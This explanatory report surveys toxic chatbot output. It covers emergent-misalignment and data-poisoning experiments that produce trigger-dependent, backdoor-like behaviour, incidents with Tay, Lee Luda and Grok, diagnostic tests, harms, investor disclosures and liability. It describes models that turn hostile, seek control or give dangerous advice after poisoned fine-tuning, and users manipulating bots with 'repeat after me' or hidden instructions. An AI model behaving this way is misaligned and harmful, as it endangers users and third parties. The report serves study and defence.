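The bad data may not need to be wrong. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers to personal questions. Each of the 90 answers matches a fact about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, and each question asks for the same unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data behaved normally in ordinary conversation, but when a question asked for that format, they called themselves Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Each of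 the 90 answers is harmless on its own, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports an even stranger route, in which models pick up violent tendencies from data that another model generated, even though the data never mentions violence. A person reading the data would find no sign of the problem.

The harm differs from that in the poisoned-conversation experiments. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on bad advice mostly gave users harmful advice, while models trained on insecure code more often said they wanted control or violated privacy. A customer of such a chatbot is more likely to get a dangerous suggestion than an insult.

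### Mixing bad data with good

Most of these experiments used only bad data, which few developers would do by accident. Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data causes misalignment by keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples and varying the share of bad ones. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad. With insecure code mixed into secure code, it appeared at 75%, and the effect was mild.

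Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and in coding any correct data prevented it. However, they write in the abstract that 10% to 25% of incorrect data does not harm moral alignment, and in the discussion that it raises dangerous outputs tenfold. Both teams kept the dataset size fixed, so their results cannot separate the effect of the share of bad examples from that of their number. The number decided the outcome in most of the backdoor experiments.

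The usual test questions don't detect all the damage, so a model trained on less bad data than these thresholds may still be harmful. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the standard questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. Then they added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer into a code template. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Some misalignment appeared even with 5%.

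They found the same with recipes. One-fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The fine-tuned models had in effect acquired an unintended backdoor, triggered by the subject or format of the bad data. This may also explain why clean conversations hid the damage from insecure code. A model can easily tell chat from code and behave differently in each, whereas secure and insecure code look alike. If the teapot shop's bad answers were all about glazes, its chatbot could pass a general safety test and still give dangerous advice whenever a customer mentioned pottery. Clean data does not always hide the effect, though. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves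 Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), models trained on a mixture of bad advice and unrelated chat remained misaligned on ordinary questions, and the subject of the advice mattered far more than the mixing.

Who wrote the bad data also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes made by people, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong answers to maths problems. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of replies were misaligned, and activation of the toxic persona feature hardly rose. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which human-written fine-tuning data has caused emergent misalignment. All the known cases used machine-written data or rewards. A company that trains a model on its staff's honest mistakes may therefore run little risk of this effect, while one that trains on conversations generated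 by a language model is closer to the conditions in the experiments.

### How newer models respond

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the subjects of much of this research, are now old. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of harmful behaviour. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

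Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate of bad replies before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. If a model gave abusive replies to 10% of the prompts before and 40% after, Δ is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 0.33. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means that every reply is bad. Many of the prompts are designed to draw out bad behaviour, so polite customers would see lower rates.

| Model | Δ for abusive and toxic content | Average Δ over all behaviours |
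|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.644 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.311 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.178 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.173 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.162 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.046 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Copies of the models trained on good answers to the same questions barely changed. Ministral's score may be too high, because fine-tuning also made that model less capable. A model's size did not predict how badly it was affected.

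The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. Qwen3.8's result may come from the training method, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model. Because Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, the method reached the attention components, which combine information from different tokens, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma 4 did change on deception, with a Δ of 0.425.

The original method, training on insecure code, has also lost some of its effect on open models. Domingues and colleagues found that, averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions from the 2025 study, but it did make the models' answers more discriminatory. They used a gentle training setting and trained each combination only once. When Costa and Vicente trained Qwen3.5, another recent open model, more forcefully on the same dataset, its alignment score fell from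 88.8 to 53.5. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026.

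## What happened when deployed chatbots turned toxic?

In the experiments on poisoned data, researchers knew why a model turned toxic because they had poisoned the data themselves. When a public chatbot turns abusive, outsiders see only its replies, and often only the company that runs it can find out why.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American and was designed to pick up language from the people who talked to it. Some users deliberately sent it racist and sexist messages, and within a day it was praising Hitler and wishing feminists dead. Microsoft switched it off after 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, so staff could not have read them all as they went out.

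Many of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning. CNN reported that users could make Tay post anything by telling it to "repeat after me". The insult came from the user's own message, and repeating it did not affect Tay's reply to the next user. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay picked it up from users.

Other replies did not depend on the trick. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. The question did not supply that answer, so Tay had probably learned it from hostile users or from its original training data. Microsoft had described the original data as cleaned and filtered, but CNN pointed out that the filtering did not seem to cover what Tay learned later. That gap would have let users poison Tay through their messages, as Weeks and colleagues later did in simulations.

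Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, its head of research, apologised and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. According to the BBC's *Tay*, he did not explain what the vulnerability was. If it was the repeat function, data poisoning may have played only a small part, and Tay is a weaker example of it than its reputation suggests.

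On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about smoking drugs, then got stuck repeating, several times a second, that people were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it down again and released a different chatbot, Zo, that December. XiaoIce, an older and similar Microsoft chatbot, had about 40 million users in China at the time and had caused no comparable trouble.

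### Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Users complained that it made offensive remarks about sexual minorities, and it also used racist and ableist language. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

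Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda turned toxic without an attack. The company also ran apps that analysed the emotions in people's conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. The country's privacy regulator found that the company had trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, Luda selected its replies from a database of 100 million messages sent by women in their twenties, rather than composing them.

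If that description is complete, every offensive reply was something a real person had written in a private chat. Some of those messages may have been harmless in their original context. "I can't stand them" might have been about noisy neighbours, but it becomes an insult when the program picks it as the answer to a question about a minority. Scatter Lab could have deleted a bad sentence from the database, which is much easier than removing something from a model's weights, but which sentence the program picked still depended on its training.

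Luda's case looks like incidental poisoning, although the regulator did not rule on why the chatbot was offensive. In April 2021 it penalised Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for using the messages without proper consent, leaving names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data, and collecting information from about 200,000 children under 14. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) describes the penalty as South Korea's first for indiscriminate use of personal information by a company using AI. Users also brought a class action over the data. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on it in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists it as under appeal.

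### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it privately, or they can tag its account in a thread on X, the social network Musk owns, and Grok will reply publicly. The other posts in the thread can become part of its context.

Changes to the system prompt had already caused two problems with the public Grok bot in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It started publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to prevent employees from changing them without review.

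On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over that weekend the company instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On July 8, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name posted a cruel message about children who had died in a Texas flood. Grok replied with an antisemitic meme about surnames. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with such people, it named Hitler, and it later called itself "MechaHitler". It also posted violent rape fantasies about a real person. Some of its Nazi references were unprompted.

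Grok stopped posting text that afternoon and produced only images for a while, then stopped producing images too. X deleted many of the posts. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the same morning, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that she did not say whether the posts were related to her resignation.

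### xAI's explanation

xAI apologised late on Friday and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that feeds the public bot had brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, which puts its end at about 3 p.m. the next day.

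To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and identified three instructions. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, together they led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its core values and to follow the earlier posts in a thread, even when they were hateful.

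If a troll posts something antisemitic and tags Grok, the instruction to match the tone makes an antisemitic reply more likely. That reply becomes part of the thread, so Grok has more antisemitic text in its context for the next request, which could make another such reply even more likely. xAI said the instructions had reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

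The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt for the July posts, not the underlying language model. By this account, the extremist text was in the context and the model's weights had not changed, so the posts were not the result of data poisoning. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

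### Reasons to doubt that the prompt was enough

The best-known objections came before xAI gave its full explanation, when people online were blaming the published line about politically incorrect claims. Solomon Messing of New York University, a co-author of the study of Chinese state media, doubted that a single line could cause the Nazi posts. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said a change in training was a more likely explanation. He argued that a careful developer would train a model not to produce hate speech and also run a detector on its output, so one missing or badly worded instruction shouldn't be enough. But he added that nobody outside xAI could be sure without knowing what was in the training data.

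In *No Grok No* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Musk's posts suggested that xAI had been fine-tuning Grok to change its politics, and Mowshowitz took fine-tuning as the default explanation, with the prompt changes contributing. He also raised the possibility of emergent misalignment.

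Grok may also have started posting toxic replies before the update that xAI blamed. Mowshowitz collected milder replies that preceded the worst ones, including one in which Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and influenced what they made. If Grok posted these before 11 p.m. on July 7, the old instructions cannot have caused them, though the weekend's prompt changes might have.

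The evidence for xAI's explanation is mostly the timing of the change and where it appeared. Hateful posts on X may have been entering Grok's training data for years, but that would not change its behaviour so sharply overnight. Reports also suggested that the public bot malfunctioned while the private version of Grok behaved normally. If the two ran on the same weights, something in the public bot's instructions or context made the difference. But the public bot may have run on a differently tuned model, and xAI has not published the results of its ablations.

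The two explanations are compatible. The same instructions will affect models differently, because safety training affects how readily a model follows instructions to abandon its usual polite tone. The old instructions probably account for when the posts appeared, and Grok's training may account for how extreme they were. Outsiders could test this by giving several models the same instructions and threads, but the most important comparison would require Grok's weights from that week.

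### How the meme came back through search

A week after the posts, users asked xAI's newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, and it answered "Hitler" or something similar. Grok 4 had no surname, so it had searched the web and found viral jokes about the earlier incident. xAI attributed the answers to these search results in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

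In this case the cause was retrieved content, and xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust websites or X posts about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The jokes, which had originated with a faulty prompt, stayed online, where a later model could train on them.

### How governments and customers reacted

On July 9 a court in Ankara blocked access to a different set of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan, the founder of the republic and religious values. *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that Turkey was the first country to censor Grok officially. A cyber-law expert told Reuters that the order concerned about 50 posts. In September a second order covered Grok's whole X account, on grounds of national security and public order, but *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported that the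 account was still accessible at the time.

After Grok made offensive remarks about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, a Polish deputy prime minister wrote to the European Commission, asking it to investigate whether the bot was breaking the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The letter cited systemic risks to fundamental rights (Tar, 2025, *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*). That September the Commission asked X for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts, according to a Cypriot report (Sigmalive, *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*). The Commission opened a formal case only in January 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images.

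The US government kept buying from xAI. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that on July 14, six days after the posts, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Citing Wired, Futurism's *Dampened Enthusiasm* reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, was about to announce a partnership with xAI when managers told staff to take Grok out of the offering, for reasons that remain unclear. A few weeks later, on September 25, GSA (2025) announced that it was offering Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 per organisation for 18 months.

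### Grok in 2026

In early March 2026, X users began asking Grok for unrestrained "vulgar" comments, and it posted them publicly. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes profane, racist posts about Islam and Hinduism. Others falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, and Rangers for the deaths at Ibrox in 1971. When people objected, Grok generated replies defending the posts and arguing that football fans are not a protected group under British hate-speech law.

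Users' requests triggered these posts, whereas some of the abuse in July 2025 was unrequested. The posts harmed bereaved families and religious groups who had no part in the requests. X has offered no technical cause beyond the requests, but weak safety training, a prompt that permits vulgarity, or both could be responsible.

X deleted the posts that Sky News reported to it. Some later requests for "vulgar" comments got no reply, which may mean that X had started blocking particular words. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". On March 9 an X executive told a parliamentary committee that some responses had been unacceptable and that engineers were investigating (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*).

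The year's larger scandal began on December 31, 2025, when users started asking Grok to undress people in real photographs. X did not restrict the feature until January 8. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The dispute is over safeguards, and nobody has suggested poisoned training data as the cause. Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, and Oregon alleges that the companies knowingly designed the product without the necessary protections. The company, now part of SpaceX, replies that the offenders broke its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok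 made child sex abuse images*).

The European case was still open in December. In October, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, narrowed its investigation of X to duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Google's AI Overviews gave racist answers in August 2026, and AI toys came off sale on Amazon that December. Neither event alone is evidence of poisoned weights. The racist answers could have come from the search results that AI Overviews draws on, and a toy maker's own instructions can make a sound model produce bad output.

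### How to tell the causes apart

Most useful tests compare two set-ups that differ in one respect. The tester sends each message to both set-ups several times and counts the toxic replies.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned weights | Run the new and the previous version of the model without instructions, memory or retrieved text, then inspect the training data added in between | Only the new version is toxic, and the harmful examples share a pattern or trace back to one contributor | None confirmed |
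| Careless data | The same | Only the new version is toxic, and the harmful examples come from ordinary sources such as old chats | Lee Luda, probably |
| System prompt | Keep the weights and replace the instructions with plain ones, then restore the old lines in different combinations | The abuse stops with the plain instructions and returns with particular lines | Grok in July 2025, by xAI's account |
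| Retrieved content | Ask the same question with search, document stores and memory switched off | The abuse stops, and the retrieved text contains it | Grok 4's surname |
| User manipulation | Start a new conversation and ask about the same subject in neutral words | Only the original conversation produces abuse | Tay's "repeat after me" tweets, Grok in March 2026 |

A short test can easily miss a fault. If a chatbot gives a toxic reply to 1% of messages, a test of 50 messages will produce none about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), and a test of 300 will produce none about 5% of the time. It is more efficient to start with the messages that drew abusive replies from the live system, along with the full context from the time.

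Tracing a chatbot's toxic output to its cause requires a record of the exact text that reached the model. xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May 2025, and in July outsiders who studied them blamed the line about politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed different lines, which had come in through other code. Mowshowitz warns that posts addressed to Grok can also contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot of apparently unprovoked abuse may not show what prompted it.

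Removing a prompt's instructions one line at a time can mislead a company about which lines cause abuse. Suppose a prompt contains three risky lines and any two are enough to cause abuse. Removing any one line leaves the other two, so the abuse continues and each line seems harmless. If all three are necessary, removing any one stops the abuse, so each seems to be the only cause. Three lines have only eight combinations, so a company can test them all.

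Comparing two versions of a chatbot can show why its replies changed only if the company changed one thing between them. In the five days after July 4, 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, accidentally restored the old ones and released a new model. Someone comparing Grok's replies from the start and end of that period could not have known which change caused a difference.

Sometimes two tests will both come back positive. For example, an instruction to match the tone of a thread produces hate speech only when the thread is hateful, so removing either the instruction or the hateful posts stops the abuse. Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant with users and xAI's later explanation may describe different parts of the same event. The operator can't choose what strangers post, so the fix is to change the instruction.

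Outsiders can run few of these tests. A company that bought its model, like the teapot shop, can change its own instructions and switch off its document store, but it can compare model versions only if the provider keeps the old one available. Usually only the provider can check the training data.

### Has deliberate poisoning made a commercial model toxic?

There is no publicly confirmed case of deliberate data poisoning making a deployed chatbot toxic. Tay is the closest, because Microsoft designed it to learn from its users and some were deliberately hostile. But Microsoft did not show how much their messages changed Tay's answers to other people. The messages used to build Lee Luda came from people who did not know a chatbot would repeat them.

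In June 2025, Musk asked X users to post politically incorrect but true statements for use in training Grok. Anyone who wanted to poison the model could have replied. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people. It is not publicly known whether xAI trained on any of the replies.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. Companies seldom publish the full results of their investigations, and a company under pressure to get its chatbot back online has little reason to keep investigating once changing the prompt stops the abuse, even if the model's weights made the original prompt so dangerous.

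## What does toxic output cost users and the organisation?

Toxic replies first harm the people who receive them, and it makes little difference to those people whether poisoned data or a careless prompt caused the replies. The poisoning experiments used simulated users or test prompts, so the evidence of harm to people comes from chatbots with no known poisoning.

### Harm to people

Much of this research concerns users in a mental health crisis. By recent estimates, 13 to 17 million US adults turn to general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. *Chatbots and Mental Health*, by De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, examined real conversations between people and companion apps, which offer simulated friends or partners. A small but not negligible share showed signs of a crisis. The researchers then tested several commercial companion apps and found they often failed to recognise distress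 or respond to it properly. Their data doesn't show what happened to the users afterwards.

Other researchers send chatbots invented messages from people in distress. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes two such studies, in which some replies contained harmful language about sexual assault and suicide. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* cites research, some of it from Stanford University, in which AI gave unsafe or incomplete advice in up to 20% of crisis scenarios. That figure counts advice that only left something out along with dangerous advice, and the models have changed since. Even a clean model sometimes gives such replies, so the harm due to poisoning is the increase over the clean model's rate. The increase can be large. After training on Cheruvu and colleagues' subtler poison, which included replies that overlooked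 signs of self-harm, LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic replies to similar messages more than four times as often.

Some families say chatbots contributed to a death. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* lists a California lawsuit by the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene when he expressed an intent to die. Kristie Carrier has sued OpenAI over the suicide of her daughter Alice. These are allegations, and the database entries don't mention poisoned data.

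Insults and harassment are harder to count, because a customer who closes the chat window may never complain. The response toxicity rate also understates how many people they reach, because it is measured per reply and a conversation contains several. If 1% of the teapot chatbot's replies are toxic and a typical customer gets five, the chance of at least one toxic reply is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. That is about 98 of 2,000 customers a month. This assumes that toxic replies occur at random. In the poisoning experiments they went mostly to people who were angry, provocative or distressed, so fewer customers would each receive more of them.

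An average can also hide abuse of a minority. Abbas and colleagues found that poisoned models could give more toxic replies to African American Vernacular English than to standard English. Suppose 200 of the shop's 2,000 customers write in a dialect that draws toxic replies 12% of the time, while the others get them 0.5% of the time. If everyone writes equally often, the overall rate is 1.65%, but the dialect speakers get toxic replies 24 times as often as the other customers. The harm also reaches people who never use the chatbot. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, use the term representational harm for discrimination and toxic content that reinforce unjust hierarchies between social groups. They caution that public records probably miss many harms to less visible groups, because incident databases depend on media coverage.

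When a model complies with a harmful request, it mostly hurts people other than the user. If a poisoned model helps someone write a scam, the user gets what they wanted and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 3,828 (43%) involved malicious use. In 1,706 of the malicious cases, they could not identify a company that had provided or deployed the system.

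### How consumers judge the brand

People may blame a company less for an algorithm's mistake than for an employee's. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports experiments in which participants read about a company's error. Some read that an algorithm had caused it, and others read that people had.

In a preliminary experiment, 403 participants read about an investment company that used either algorithms or human managers. Some read about an error that lost customers' money, and others read about no error. The company's average rating was 5.55 when its algorithms succeeded and 4.55 when they made an error, a fall of 1.00. With human managers, the rating fell by 1.68, from 5.31 to 3.63. The algorithm's error therefore lowered the rating about 60% as much as the human error did.

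In one experiment, 157 participants read about a fictional electronics retailer that ran a charity campaign with an offensive headline about destroying "the Chinese Virus", then apologised and changed it. Participants could donate part of their $1.50 payment through the retailer. They gave an average of 20.7 cents if they had read that an algorithm designed the advertisement, and 7.8 cents if they had read that managers did.

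Srinivasan and Abi explain the difference by how much of a mind people attribute to whatever made the error. In an experiment about faulty cruise control in Fiat Chrysler cars, participants rated the algorithm less able than employees to think and plan, and held it less responsible. These lower ratings accounted for only part of the difference in brand ratings.

The advantage vanished when the algorithm had features that chatbots usually have. The table gives average brand ratings, where higher is better.

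| Error | After an algorithm's error | After a human error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cruise control | 4.59 | 4.17 | +0.42 |
| Investment losses, unnamed algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 | +0.62 |
| Investment losses, algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 | +0.11 |
| Offensive posts in Twitter timelines, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 | +0.56 |
| Offensive posts in Twitter timelines, machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 | +0.01 |
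| University misjudges applicants' test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 | +0.47 |
| University misjudges applicants' personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 | −0.52 |
| Bad fashion advice, no interaction with the customer | 3.82 | 3.37 | +0.45 |
| Bad fashion advice, after interaction with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 | −0.07 |

The teapot shop's chatbot learns from data, talks with customers and may well have a name. It also has to judge tone, which is more like judging personality than adding up test scores. Its owner should therefore not expect much leniency. However, the experiments did not test all four features together, so their combined effect is unknown.

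The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in ratings. If a name makes people blame an algorithm more because it seems human, participants should have rated the error at the investment company as more human when the algorithm was called Charles. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were close, at 4.26 with the name and 4.15 without it. They did not rate the machine-learning algorithm as significantly more human than the ordinary one either.

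In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises companies that give a program a name and a personality, as Microsoft did with Tay, to watch more closely for errors and plan for damage control. She also suggests publicising technological supervision and perhaps keeping quiet about human supervision. In an experiment with 368 participants, Fiat Chrysler's rating after an algorithm's error was 4.71 when the company promised more technological supervision and 4.13 when it promised more human supervision. This finding concerns what to announce, so it is no reason to stop having staff read the program's replies.

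The companion-app research is more relevant to toxic chatbot output. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, consumers reacted negatively to chatbots that gave unhelpful or risky replies to people in distress. The researchers regard this reaction as a reputational risk for AI companies.

Experiments like these measure what people think soon after reading about an error, often at a fictional company. They show that a failure can change opinions of a brand, but not how many customers would leave or whether they would come back. Srinivasan and Abi ran their experiments before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model.

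### Share prices and lasting damage

Researchers usually estimate the financial cost of an incident with an event study, which compares a company's share price with what the wider market would predict. The abnormal return on a day is

abnormal return = *R* − (α + β*R*ₘ)

*R* is the return on the company's shares and *R*ₘ the return on the market. The researchers estimate α and β from the shares' earlier behaviour. Suppose α is 0, β is 1.2, and the market falls by 1% on the day of an incident. The expected return is then −1.2%, so if the shares fall by 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

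In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell, with larger drops at small companies and in recent years. Accuracy failures had the strongest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. An abusive chatbot could fall under safety or fairness. If investors react least to unfairness, a company whose chatbot insults a minority may lose less market value than one whose chatbot quotes the wrong price, so the fall in its share price would be a poor measure of the harm.

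*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger figure, an average cumulative loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, but from a sample of only five US firms. If one of them had fallen by 60% for some other reason, that would account for 12 of the 21 percentage points. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without, but firms already in trouble may be more likely to have incidents. For the financial industry as a whole, the three-day loss was only 0.13%.

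Statistical corrections can make such losses disappear. Cyber incidents tend to make share prices more volatile, and the returns of different companies often move together, so noise can look like a loss in a standard test. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrected for both problems in a study of incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant market-wide effect, although earlier studies had. Cyber incidents are a different kind of failure, but the same two problems can affect event studies of AI.

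None of this measures lasting damage to a brand, because event studies usually cover only a few days. The known cases suggest that reputational damage doesn't always end a product line and that legal disputes can last much longer than the bad publicity. Microsoft released another chatbot within months of withdrawing Tay, and the US government began offering Grok to its agencies less than three months after the "MechaHitler" posts. The class action against Scatter Lab over Lee Luda's training data led to a ruling more than four years after the company suspended the chatbot. But these cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the toxic replies.

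### What companies tell investors

Many more companies now warn investors about AI, but these warnings are judgements about what might happen and don't measure losses. Listed companies in the US must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers over 30,000 annual filings from more than 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the warnings were generic.

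The share of S&P 500 companies that publicly disclosed AI risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025). Reputational risk was the most common concern, cited by 38%. Only 42 companies, about 8% of the index, linked reputational risk to consumer-facing AI, a category that includes inappropriate replies, errors and breakdowns in service. A later Conference Board report, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, puts the share that disclosed any AI risk at 83% as of December 2025.

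Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned about the kinds of harm that their AI later caused. They used language models to sort incidents and passages from company filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. In half of the 1,901 incidents where the company had filed reports both before and after, it had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report.

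Companies now usually disclose the risk of toxic content. Among incidents of discrimination or toxic content that affected groups or society, companies failed to disclose the risk in 85% of cases before 2024 (120 of 141) and in 3% since (2 of 62). But one sentence about possible offensive output counts as disclosure, so the improvement may be mostly in the wording of reports. In the 845 cases where a company warned of the relevant risk both before and after an incident, 45% of the warnings stayed the same and 44% changed only in general terms. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

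Companies that only deploy AI had warned of the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that provide it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can leave out risks specific to AI. A provider can also change a model without telling the deployer. The study excludes companies that don't file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

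Companies that did change a product did so after pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Snap, which added safeguards to its My AI chatbot. They also cite research finding that share prices fell less after incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. That gives a company a reason to publish a broad warning whether or not it improves its chatbot.

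### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes?

A company generally can't avoid responsibility for its chatbot's statements by blaming the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The customer had lost money by relying on a false statement, whereas someone insulted by a chatbot may have no financial loss to claim.

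Providers face lawsuits over harm to users. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued Character Technologies, whose companion chatbot he had used. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including some that treated the app as a defective product, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

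The EU has rewritten its product liability directive to include software, and EU countries must apply the new version to products sold from December 9, 2026. It lets people claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A single cruel reply would rarely cause such harm, but dangerous medical advice could.

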